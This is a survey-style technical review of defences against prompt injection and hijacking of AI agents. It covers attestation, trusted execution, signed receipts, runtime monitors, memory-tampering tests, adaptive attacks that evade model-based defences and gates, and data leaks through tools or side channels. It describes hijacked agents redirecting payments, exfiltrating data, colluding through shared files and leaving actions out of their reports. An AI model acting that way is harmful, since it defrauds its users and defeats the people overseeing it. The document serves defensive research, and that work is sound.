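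These tests covered individual actions. The full design would also compare the sequence of actions with a trusted record of the intended sequence, but Gan and colleagues leave a large-scale test of this to future work. Even with this comparison, a payment to a thief would probably produce nearly the same signal as a payment to the landlord, because only a few digits differ.

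## What can attestation prove about a running agent?

Attestation offers another way to check an agent when the computer's own software may be giving false reports. The signed evidence can cover four different things:

| Attestation of | Evidence | What it can establish about the rent errand |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Hashes of the model, tools and system prompt | The approved assistant was running |
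| Computation | A signed link between inputs and outputs | The assistant's own model and software produced the payment call |
| Actions | Signed receipts | The bank received the payment request and accepted it |
| Conformity with a policy | Signed observations, compared with a list of limits | The assistant used only permitted files, websites and programs |

All four statements can be true in a month when a thief receives the rent.

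### The agent's configuration

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system that lets an organisation check what an outside agent is running. The agent's owner puts the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the approved system prompt into a signed identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token before it acts. Checking only the agent's key and certificate would miss a change of model, because neither changes when the model does.

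Nguyen and Husain tested a simplified version in a simulated group of universities, with five agent models and up to 75 attempts at each attack. Identity and certificate checks were already on, so the table shows what the configuration check added:

| Attack | Stopped without the configuration check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool | 81% | 100% |
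| Altering the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hiding an instruction in a document | 52% | 52% |

Without the check, attacks were stopped only when the models refused to carry them out. None refused after a model swap, because the substitute carried out its assigned task. The hidden instruction is a prompt injection, which Nguyen and Husain treat as a separate problem. The configuration check made no difference to whether models followed it. Two of the five models followed it every time, and another resisted it in 93% of attempts.

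The guarantee is also weaker than the 100% figures suggest. The computer that runs the agent produces the report, so an attacker who controls that computer could report the approved hashes while running something else. In the simulation, the check identified the tool's code by name instead of hashing it, so an altered tool with the same names would presumably pass.

### Why every hash still matches

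Suppose the system hashes every part of the tenant's assistant that should stay fixed, and an instruction planted in the invoice then makes the assistant forward her mail. The model's weights, the tools' code and the system prompt haven't changed, so every hash still matches. The planted instruction entered through the context, where the assistant is supposed to receive invoices. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes the same point about credentials, which remain valid throughout a hijack because the agent's identity hasn't changed.

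Hashing the context as well would not solve this, because the context is different every month even when the invoice is legitimate, so a verifier has no expected hash to compare it with. C-FLAT avoided a similar problem by hashing a program's execution path instead of its data, but it needed a list of valid paths, and an agent has no such list.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area, enforced by the processor, in which a program can run without the computer's owner or operating system being able to read or alter it. It can also serve as the trusted component in attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a version that covers an agent's responses as well as its program. The TEE first takes the usual measurement m, a hash of a program f. After f has turned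 an input x into a response r, it computes

d = Hash(x, r)

The TEE then signs a document containing m and d. A verifier who has the program's source code checks m and the signature as in start-up attestation, then checks d against the input and response.

Jin and colleagues use attestation to let developers prove that a particular safety filter, or guardrail, ran on an agent's response. The measured program contains the filter and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through it. The agent loads afterwards as secret data, so the developer doesn't have to reveal how it works. In tests, verification detected every change to the filter's code, the signed document or the response. Running inside the TEE added 34% to response times on average, and the computer cost about 18 times as much per hour as one typically used to run the agent without a TEE.

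A valid proof shows only that the filter ran. One of the filters in the tests, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of unsafe content. The filter's code also has to be public, so a dishonest developer can look for ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the result as proof of safety. Their test agent used GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the measurement covered the code that called the model but not the model itself.

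*AgenTEE* (2026) runs agents in isolated environments on Arm processors, with less than 5.15% overhead. It protects the agent from other software on the device, but the model inside remains vulnerable to injection. Otsuka and colleagues note that a TEE will faithfully execute a corrupted agent. In the month of an attack, x would include the altered invoice, r would be the payment to the thief, and d would correctly link the two.

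### Verifiable execution traces

An agent's run usually involves several services, and no single TEE covers them all. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) extends the evidence to a whole trace. An identity document lists the agent's model and tools and specifies how to verify the output of each. The company hosting the agent supplies a proof for every step, and the verifier checks the proofs and whether the steps fit together. The adversary is the hosting company, which might replace the model or invent a response.

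There are several ways to prove a step, with very different costs:

| Method | How it works | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| TEE proxy | A TEE relays messages to an outside service and signs a record of them | 1–20% more than a direct call |
| Web Proof | A notary helps to run the encrypted connection without being able to read it, then signs a commitment to the contents | 15–80% more for the first message, but two to eight times as long by the 32nd |
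| Cryptographic proof of the computation | The prover shows mathematically that the model computed the output correctly | About 15 seconds per token, for a network with only 61,000 parameters |

Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that fetched public prices through a TEE proxy and used Web Proofs for calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, since those calls could contain secrets. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average, so the method is practical for infrequent decisions such as paying rent.

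However, a Web Proof shows that a message came from a particular service, but not that the service computed it correctly. Grigor and colleagues assume that the outside services work as specified, and they define an output as authentic if it appears in a valid trace of the agent. If the tenant's real mailbox returned a thief's invoice and the real model responded with a payment to the thief, the trace would be valid and the payment would count as authentic. The proofs would help the tenant if the company running her assistant had itself changed the account number.

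The system also doesn't guarantee freshness, so the host could present an old proof as new. Ordinary attestation prevents this with a fresh challenge. The host can also withhold outputs it doesn't want anyone to see.

### A signed record of the rent payment

A receipt is a signed record of one action, and its value depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent's tools signs each receipt with a key the model doesn't have, so the model can't forge a receipt for a mailbox search that never happened. But whoever operates that software still can. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the call should sign instead, because it observes the action and is independent of the agent's operator.

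In Figuera's protocol, called Sello, the tenant's bank would issue the receipt. A simplified version might look like this:

```
agent        = reference to the tenant's authorisation token
action       = pay
input hash   = Hash(landlord's account, $1,200)
output hash  = Hash("payment accepted")
status       = success
time         = 1 December, 09:14
signature    = the bank's
```

If a thief had altered the invoice, the input hash would be Hash(thief's account, $1,200). Everything else could be the same, and the bank's signature would still be valid. The tenant could recompute the hash with the account number in her lease, find that it didn't match, and use the receipt as evidence that the money went elsewhere. She couldn't tell from the hash where it went, but the bank could include the account number in an optional field.

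The receipt proves that the bank received and accepted a payment request made with her assistant's token, but not that she wanted the payment. Even a signed copy of her request wouldn't settle this, because she asked the assistant to pay the invoice, and it did so in both cases. A mismatch with her lease doesn't prove fraud either, since the landlord may have changed banks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* lists as an open problem how to attest that someone with verified authority approved an agent's action.

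Receipts are more useful for finding actions that the assistant left out of its summary. If the invoice made the assistant forward her mail, a receipt from the mail service would show the forwarding even if the assistant reported only "Rent paid". Figuera therefore suggests comparing agents' own reports with receipts. Receipts would not reveal a false claim about next month's rent, because it involves no extra action.

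The tenant also needs to know that no receipts are missing. Nguyen and Husain's system keeps a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one. Editing an entry or deleting one from the middle breaks the chain, but deleting the last entries does not, because nothing records how long the chain should be. If the payment to the thief was the assistant's last action, someone could delete its entry and the log would still be valid.

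Sello instead encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log that independent witnesses check for alterations. The log's operator could still return only ten of the owner's twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. A service that doesn't take part produces no receipts. Creating a receipt takes the service only about half a millisecond, but Figuera acknowledges that no services had adopted the protocol and that services have little reason to.

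Someone also has to compare the receipts with what the agent was supposed to do. In *Verifiability-First Agents*, Gupta (2025) gives this job to separate audit agents, which use rules and small models to compare each receipt with a written specification. The audit agents took 12 seconds on average to detect a violation, which may be too slow to stop a payment. Gupta gives their false-alarm rate as 9% in one place and under 7% in another.

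### Evidence that an agent followed a policy

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) present AEGIS, a system that collects evidence from the operating system and compares it with a policy while an agent runs. They designed it for computing clusters, where many researchers share machines and storage. An agent on a cluster inherits all of its user's access, so a hijacked agent can read every file the user can, across all projects. It can then send data out through its encrypted connection to the language model, a connection the cluster has to allow.

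Each agent gets a profile that limits which files, network addresses and programs it may use, how much data it may send, how long it may run, and whether it may share data with other agents. The limits can come from three sources:

- The user can write them.
- A language model can infer them from the task description.
- The cluster can supply a template for a common kind of job, such as data analysis.

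The system signs the profile and ties it to one job, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive profile. A monitor in the operating system records when the agent opens files, reads or writes data, connects to the network or starts programs. Once a second, the monitor sends a signed bundle of this evidence to a central verifier. If the verifier finds a violation, it can slow the job, remove its access to shared files, suspend it or end it, depending on how serious the violation is.

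The verifier also compares agents with one another. It raises an alert if one agent writes to a shared file and another reads it soon afterwards, because two hijacked agents could use the file to pass on stolen data.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four attacks: instructions planted in shared data, instructions left by another user's job on the same machine, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to send out data. AEGIS detected all four in each of three trials, typically half a second after the attack began. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is very little research data but enough for a password or secret key.

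In a separate controlled test, the constraints and the comparison between agents caught three of the four attacks (75%). AEGIS caught the fourth, the compromised tool, only with an optional layer that searches tool outputs and messages for the signatures of known attacks. The 100% result therefore depends partly on signatures that a new attack may not contain. The constraints also had to be detailed, because a policy that only restricted file paths caught none of the four. The test included only one example of each kind of attack, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often AEGIS would detect other attacks.

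AEGIS raised no false alarms on six legitimate workflows, but six is a small sample. A system that wrongly flagged a third of legitimate workflows would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the six.

The evidence is only as reliable as the components that produce and check it. Li and colleagues assume that the operating system's kernel, the monitor on each machine, the job scheduler and the verifier's signing keys are all secure. The profile must also be trustworthy. If it leaves out an important limit, an agent can exceed that limit without committing a violation, so Li and colleagues recommend human review of inferred profiles and templates where security matters most.

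On the tenant's computer, a monitor like this would record that her assistant connected to her bank and how much data it sent, but it couldn't read the recipient's account number inside the encrypted message. A payment to a thief would therefore produce almost the same evidence as a payment to the landlord, and both would pass the verifier's policy check.

### Saved memory and settings

Many agents keep files of memories, instructions and settings that influence later sessions, and a hijacked agent can change these files. For example, after reading a planted invoice, the assistant might save a thief's account number as the landlord's. It could then send the tenant's payments to the thief for months, even if later invoices are genuine and the assistant's model, tools and system prompt still match their approved hashes.

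A hash of the memory file would reveal the change, but the assistant is supposed to update its memory. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well ordinary operating-system defences handle this problem. It assumes that the agent has already been hijacked and that the operating system and the defences are secure.

Their main argument concerns the information a defence has. Let a be a malicious update, ℓ a legitimate one, and π(x) everything the defence observes about an update x, such as the account, the file and the type of operation. If

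π(a) = π(ℓ)

then the defence must treat both updates the same way. It can block both or allow both. This doesn't apply to a defence that has more information, such as whether the user has approved the update.

Chen and colleagues tested access controls against six ways of changing or deleting an agent's memory file. Making the file read-only stopped three of them, and also changing its owner stopped four. Three stronger controls, including the Linux security tools AppArmor and Landlock, stopped all six but also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

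Detectors had a similar problem. The table compares four of them on 55 attacks and 60 normal runs:

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks detected | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changes to monitored files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of six system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| A decision tree | Features of each write, such as size and timing | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

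AIDE flagged every normal run in which the agent updated its own files. STIDE, which works much like Forrest and colleagues' detector, flagged nearly everything. The decision tree raised far fewer false alarms, but it could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks because the others didn't involve the kind of write it analyses.

The operating system was much better at recording who had changed what. In 21 attacks and 21 matching runs without an attack, it identified the altered file and traced the change to the agent every time. When the planted text came from a file, the record usually showed the agent reading that file before making the change. But the attack-free runs showed the same pattern, so the record couldn't distinguish a malicious update from a legitimate one.

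Backups can undo the damage if the agent can't modify them. When the agent's account could modify the backups, an attack destroyed them along with the memory. In a further test, protected backups restored the files correctly after all eight attacks. Someone still has to decide which backup to restore, because a recent one may already contain the thief's account number. Restoring an older one would remove that number, but also anything useful the assistant had saved since, such as the date the tenant's lease ends.

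## Do the checks hold against attackers who know them?

Most results so far come from AgentDojo and similar benchmarks, whose attacks predate the defences. A low attack success rate on these benchmarks shows that a defence stops those attacks, but it is much weaker evidence that the defence will stop attacks written by people who know how it works.

Abbasi and colleagues found five phrases in nearly all of AgentDojo's hijacked runs. A filter that searched only for those phrases would score almost perfectly on those runs but would miss an attacker who used other words. A detector trained on benchmark data can accidentally learn to do nearly the same thing.

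Tests of defences also lag behind research on attacks. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 14 use automated search to find effective attack text, yet developers still test defences mainly on handwritten attacks. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes attacks made as strong as possible, because weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

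A successful adaptive attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the attacker may have been unskilled or given up early.

### Defences that rely on a model's judgement

Many defences depend on a model to recognise malicious text or to ignore it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences of this kind and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. These defences are vulnerable because the attacker writes the text the model has to judge, and can keep rewriting it until the model gets it wrong.

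Fine-tuning a model to resist injected instructions, as StruQ and SecAlign do, doesn't remove this weakness. The adaptive attacks by Jia and colleagues that defeated Attention Tracker also succeeded almost every time against StruQ on the MMLU-PI benchmark, and 88% of the time against SecAlign.

Several runtime checks, including Agent-Sentry and AgentArmor, depend partly on a model's judgement. AlignmentCheck's judge is a little less exposed to planted text when it doesn't receive the tool results, because the text can then reach it only through what the agent writes in its tool calls.

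Narisetty and colleagues don't conclude that such defences are useless. Some keep the success rate of ordinary attacks low, which makes them worth having as one layer among several, but they can't guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts.

### What an attacker has to do to a gate

A gate can be made of ordinary code, such as a rule that permits payments only to the account a tenant has saved for her landlord. No wording in an invoice can make that rule accept another account, so the attacker has to find a harmful action that the policy allows or interfere with something the policy depends on.

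Narisetty and colleagues propose a test protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and can optimise text against the gate, falsify labels where outsiders can influence them, try to deceive the person who approves exceptions, and look for side channels. Side channels leak information indirectly, for instance through an error that occurs only when a secret has a certain value. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two in their own system. The protocol counts approval requests as well as successful attacks, because frequent requests give an attacker more chances to deceive the user.

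In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reported that nobody had yet run a standard, independent test of this kind across the published gates. Progent's developers had tried adaptive attacks on their own system, which succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues then ran a small independent test of Progent.

### The independent test of Progent

Progent's developers used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write and revise the policy. Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for both tasks. They kept Progent's default settings, which let a revision add permissions as well as remove them.

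The experiment paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments with every attacker goal there, for about 160 cases. It left out the travel environment because the small model kept getting stuck in very long loops. The undefended agent faced a standard AgentDojo attack. The agent with Progent faced the same attack and then an adaptive one aimed at the model that revises the policy, which is the only part of Progent's check that isn't ordinary code.

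The table gives the average of three runs. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of user tasks completed while under attack:

| Environment | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 / 31.9 | 1.9 / 31.9 | 3.7 / 31.0 |
| Slack | 58.3 / 47.5 | 10.8 / 20.8 | 4.2 / 19.2 |
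| Workspace | 0.0 / 56.3 | 0.0 / 28.5 | 0.0 / 27.1 |
| Average | 25.8 / 45.2 | 4.2 / 27.1 | 2.6 / 25.8 |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack didn't raise it. The rate was 4.2% with the standard attack and 2.6% with the adaptive one, a small difference of roughly six successful attacks per run versus four. The results varied little across the three runs, but all three used the same cases, so this shows only that the test is repeatable. Other tasks might give different results.

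A weak attack could explain the low figure. The planted text had to influence both the agent and the policy writer, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that wording meant to get past the policy writer was less effective against the agent. The study didn't run the adaptive attack against the undefended agent, which would have helped to settle this. If the attack had rarely succeeded there either, Progent contributed little to the low figure. The study also used a single handwritten attack, without the automated optimisation that had defeated StruQ.

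The agent may also have been too weak to carry out the attacks. No attack succeeded in the workspace environment, even without a defence. In one run that Narisetty and colleagues inspected, the agent read a planted instruction in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the user's question. When they gave the agent the six workspace attack goals directly, it achieved only three. A more capable agent might achieve more of an attacker's goals, as the original AgentDojo tests suggested.

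The gate reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. It also required about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model had to write the policy and reconsider it after tool calls. Progent's developers had reported almost no loss of utility with GPT-4o, so the small model may have written policies that were too strict. If so, some of the security in the Slack tests came from limiting what the agent could do overall, including the attacker's task. The banking result is better evidence for the gate, because successful attacks fell by nine-tenths while utility stayed the same.

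Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds its security tools on gates of this kind and so has a commercial interest in a good result for Progent. They acknowledge the test's limits and say only that the result is consistent with gates being harder to beat. They name two attacks that remain untested, one optimised with access to the model's internals and one that uses only actions the policy already permits.

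### Detectors that read traces

Trace detectors have had even less adaptive testing than gates. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven and found that only one, Praetor, had been tested against adaptive attackers. Dang tried attacks that open with a few legitimate steps, as an attacker who knew that Praetor tracked sequences might do, and all of them failed once Praetor kept three earlier calls in memory. This is encouraging, but it depends on the attacks Dang chose. A harder test would be to search for harmful sequences that the detector already accepts, as in Wagner and Soto's mimicry attacks.

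Abbasi and colleagues' experiments assume an attacker who does not adapt to the detector, so their precision figures may be too favourable for a detector whose design is public. For example, if an adaptive attacker halved the share of hijacks caught by their detector with 7.6% precision, and the number of false alarms stayed the same, precision would fall to about 4%.

An attacker also directly controls some of these detectors' inputs. Several of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors use the length of tool results, and the attacker writes part of those results. Other features, such as which tools the agent calls, are harder to control because they depend on what the hijacked agent does.

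### Published rates for frontier models

The more hijacking attempts the model resists on its own, the fewer the surrounding checks have to stop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives unusually detailed results. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the figures below are for the previous version.

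The first set comes from a fixed benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. It contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, drawn from public competitions of the kind that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. The table gives the estimated chance, in per cent, that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
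|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because the attacks were often tailored to them and made them look worse. Leaving them out was sensible, but it means that nobody had tailored these attacks to the models in the table.

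A second test used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran on the same scenarios against newer ones. It made 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The last column adds Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them:

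| Model, with reasoning on | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% (31) | 86.9% (40) | 34.1% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |

On the fixed benchmark's coding scenarios, attackers had a 0.3% chance of success against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. The stronger version of the Shade attacker succeeded in more than half of its single attempts. The scenarios differ, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter. Changing the attacker can also reverse how models rank. Opus 5 was more resistant than Fable 5.1 to the earlier version of Shade, but less resistant to the stronger version.

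Fable 5.1's figures also reflect another safeguard. When a classifier flags a request as a possible cyberattack, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Some attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, but none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the classifier may have passed the harder attacks to Opus 4.8.

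Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, and real attackers rarely know the exact task or get 200 tries at it. The test still exposes a weakness that the fixed benchmark almost entirely missed.

Attacks on agents that use a browser or a graphical screen succeeded less often. Across 14 computer-use scenarios, two of Shade's 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. In 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, 2.6% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded in auto mode. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. But the browser attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7, so this result doesn't measure how well auto mode resists attacks designed to defeat it.

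OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also vary with the route an attack takes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model rarely failed when injections were typed directly into the chat, but that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. An attack in the tenant's invoice would arrive through outside content.

### Why repeated attempts matter

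If each attempt succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The rates that Narisetty and colleagues cite for the older Claude Opus 4.5 came from adaptive attacks, and they rose more slowly than this formula predicts:

| Attempts | Predicted from the first attempt | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
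| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The likely reason is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail repeatedly in others, so a hundred attempts at one scenario aren't a hundred independent chances. Even so, a defence that failed in about one of every twenty attempts failed in most cases against a persistent attacker.

Success rates per attempt can therefore make a safeguard look better than it is. With Opus 5, the probes cut the stronger Shade's success rate from 90.9% to 18.2% of attempts, but Shade still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Agents that operate a screen have shown the same pattern. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

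This matters more if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. A thief who sends the tenant 200 altered invoices will probably attract attention. An attacker who doesn't care which tenant pays can instead send one invoice to each of many people. Anthropic makes this point about an email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a thousand agents read the email, on average one would be hijacked, and no user would have received more than one suspicious message.

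## Which hijacks can stay within the permitted path?

An attacker who can't get past a gate can still look for harmful actions that its policy allows. Narisetty and colleagues named this as one of the attacks nobody had tried on Progent. If every check works as designed, what an attacker can still do depends on what the checks were meant to guarantee.

In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, a position paper from May 2026, Qu, Xu and colleagues compare an agent to a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if the machine instructions do what the code says. By analogy, an agent is secure if its actions do what the user meant, even under attack. They break this down into four properties:

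| Property | What it requires | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from the authenticated user | The assistant forwards the tenant's mail because an invoice tells it to |
| Data-flow integrity | Values in tool calls obey rules about where data may come from and go | The assistant emails her bank details to someone with no right to them |
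| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant text doesn't change the agent's decisions | Empty praise in a review changes which plumber it books |
| Tool integrity | Every tool does only what its description says | A PDF reader secretly copies her files to a stranger |

For judgment integrity, let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. Let δ be added text that wouldn't change the answer of someone who reasoned correctly. Then the agent must satisfy

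J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every such δ, where ⊕ means adding the text to the data.

Qu and colleagues reviewed eleven defences, five of them built for the agent OpenClaw. "Full" means that a defence provably enforces a property, and "partial" that it has a relevant mechanism an attacker might get around:

| Defence | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
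| Progent | Partial | Guaranteed only for what its policy specifies | None | None |
| TaskShield, DRIFT | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| IronClaw, SeClaw, SecureClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |

No defence fully covers all four properties, and none guarantees judgment or tool integrity. The ratings are based on reading the designs, without testing them against attacks.

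### Whether the four properties are enough

Qu and colleagues argue that an agent with none of these violations is secure. At each step, the agent reasons, constructs a tool call or runs a tool. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning, instruction and data-flow integrity protect the construction of the call, and tool integrity protects its execution. This argument works only if the definitions cover everything that can go wrong at each step, and they seem to miss some cases.

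A tenant's rent invoice might contain a thief's account number. Anyone who had only the invoice would conclude that the rent should go to that account, so the number isn't irrelevant text and the judgment condition doesn't apply. Instruction integrity holds because the tenant did ask the assistant to pay the invoice. Data-flow integrity is violated only if someone has written a rule about where account numbers may come from. The four properties therefore protect her only if someone separately supplies the right policy.

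The definitions also have to apply to the whole system. In the job applicant experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the notification agent treated the agent that called it as its user and obeyed it. Instruction integrity rules this out only if "user" means the person who made the original request. The four properties are a useful checklist, but the argument that they are sufficient is informal and not a proof.

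### Misleading an agent without a forbidden action

A planted review can change which plumber the tenant's assistant books without any forbidden tool call. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how easily web pages can mislead agents in this way. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. In each attack, they replaced up to three of ten search results with invented pages that promoted a product or service, then checked whether the agent recommended it:

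| What the planted results contained | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the agent | 0.3% |
| A false claim that appeared only in the search summary | 1.2% |
| Hidden false claims | 2.4% |
| One page that imitated an official source | 14.2% |
| Several pages that seemed to agree independently | 24.8% |
| Pages that also cited one another | 37.2% |

Models that almost never obeyed a planted instruction were thus often persuaded by planted evidence. Attack success varied widely between models, from zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. The test assumes that the attacker can get pages into the top search results, which may be difficult in practice. Resistance also came with false alarms. In a separate test on add-ons for agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the genuine OpenClaw in 8 of 10 cases when there was no attack.

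Since the planted pages contained false facts, a careful person might have believed them too. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) came closer to testing the judgment condition. It mainly targeted Jev, a commercial model that outputs only a probability, an option or a score. Planted instructions steer just 1.8% of Jev's decisions. Wang and colleagues instead added comments that were labelled as coming from an outsider, stated no new facts and gave no commands. These comments reversed 75 of 216 correct decisions by Jev (35%) and between 47% and 67% of correct decisions by five other models. An independent check found that the comments followed these rules in 65 of the 75 cases. The attacker could query the model up to 100 times per decision, but successful attacks needed only 14 queries on average.

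The Provenance Gate defence has the model decide again without the outsiders' comments and uses that decision. It stopped all 75 attacks, which is guaranteed if the labels are correct and the model gives the same answer to the same input. Four prompt-based defences, such as telling the model to ignore the comments, stopped between 41% and 57% of the attacks. However, the gate also ignores an outsider who correctly points out a mistake, and it needs enough trusted information to decide without the comments. Most of the evidence about a plumber is reviews by strangers, so removing all untrusted text would leave the assistant with little information.

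Subtler cues can also affect agents' judgments. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that cues such as a prestigious affiliation made models worse at judging academic papers. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes earlier work in which changes to ratings, product order and sales messages predictably shifted shopping agents' choices.

Deleting suspicious sentences isn't safe, because an honest review may contain one. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) compared 48 configurations and found that defences with similar hijack rates differed in how faithfully the model processed the text. A model that ignores everything resembling an instruction may avoid a hijack but give the tenant a poor summary.

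### Tools that do more than they say

Most of the gates treat tools as trustworthy, but many agents now load skills, which are third-party add-ons. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from public repositories on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Of these, 607 required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A few large campaigns produced much of the sample, so the next campaign could look quite different.

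*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) distinguishes attacks through a skill's written instructions from attacks through its code. To follow a harmful instruction, the agent usually has to make another tool call, which a gate can check. But harmful code runs inside the tool, after the gate has approved the call.

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, demonstrated an attack that stays within the permitted path, using a tool that extracts text from documents. The tool had a valid signature and worked as advertised, but it also kept a salary sheet from one call and added it to a later request about an invoice. That request went to an outside service that was allowed to receive the invoice but not the salary sheet. The agent's own calls were all legitimate, and a signature proves only who published the code.

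MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta, limits which files and internet addresses a tool can use. It blocked a direct transfer to a forbidden address in all three trials but missed the hidden salary sheet in all three. In a larger test, restricting addresses stopped all 71 malicious variants that sent data to the attacker's own server but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one.

Aun and colleagues therefore limit what the tool receives. Their system runs each call in one or more temporary copies of the tool, gives each copy only the data its destination is allowed to have, and then discards the copies. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the alternatives they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. The guarantee depends on correct labels and isolated copies, and it covers only leaks. A payment tool must be able to move money, so a malicious one could still send the tenant's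 rent to a thief.

### Leaks through side channels

Even when a tool call contains no secret, the fact that it happened may reveal one. Suppose planted text makes an agent send a stranger a greeting only if the tenant's bank balance is above a certain amount. The greeting contains no private data, but the stranger learns something about her balance by receiving it. Qu and colleagues define data-flow integrity in terms of the data in tool calls, so this leak seems to fall outside their definition.

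CaMeL can block this simple version because it tracks which secret a condition depends on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a gap in that tracking. When a condition that depends on a secret determines whether a variable changes, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if it changes. An unchanged variable remains public, even though the lack of a change also reveals the result of the condition.

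Refusals can leak information too. CaMeL retries after an error, and the retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks secrets. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it. Given these leaks, the "full" rating for CaMeL's data-flow integrity looks too generous.

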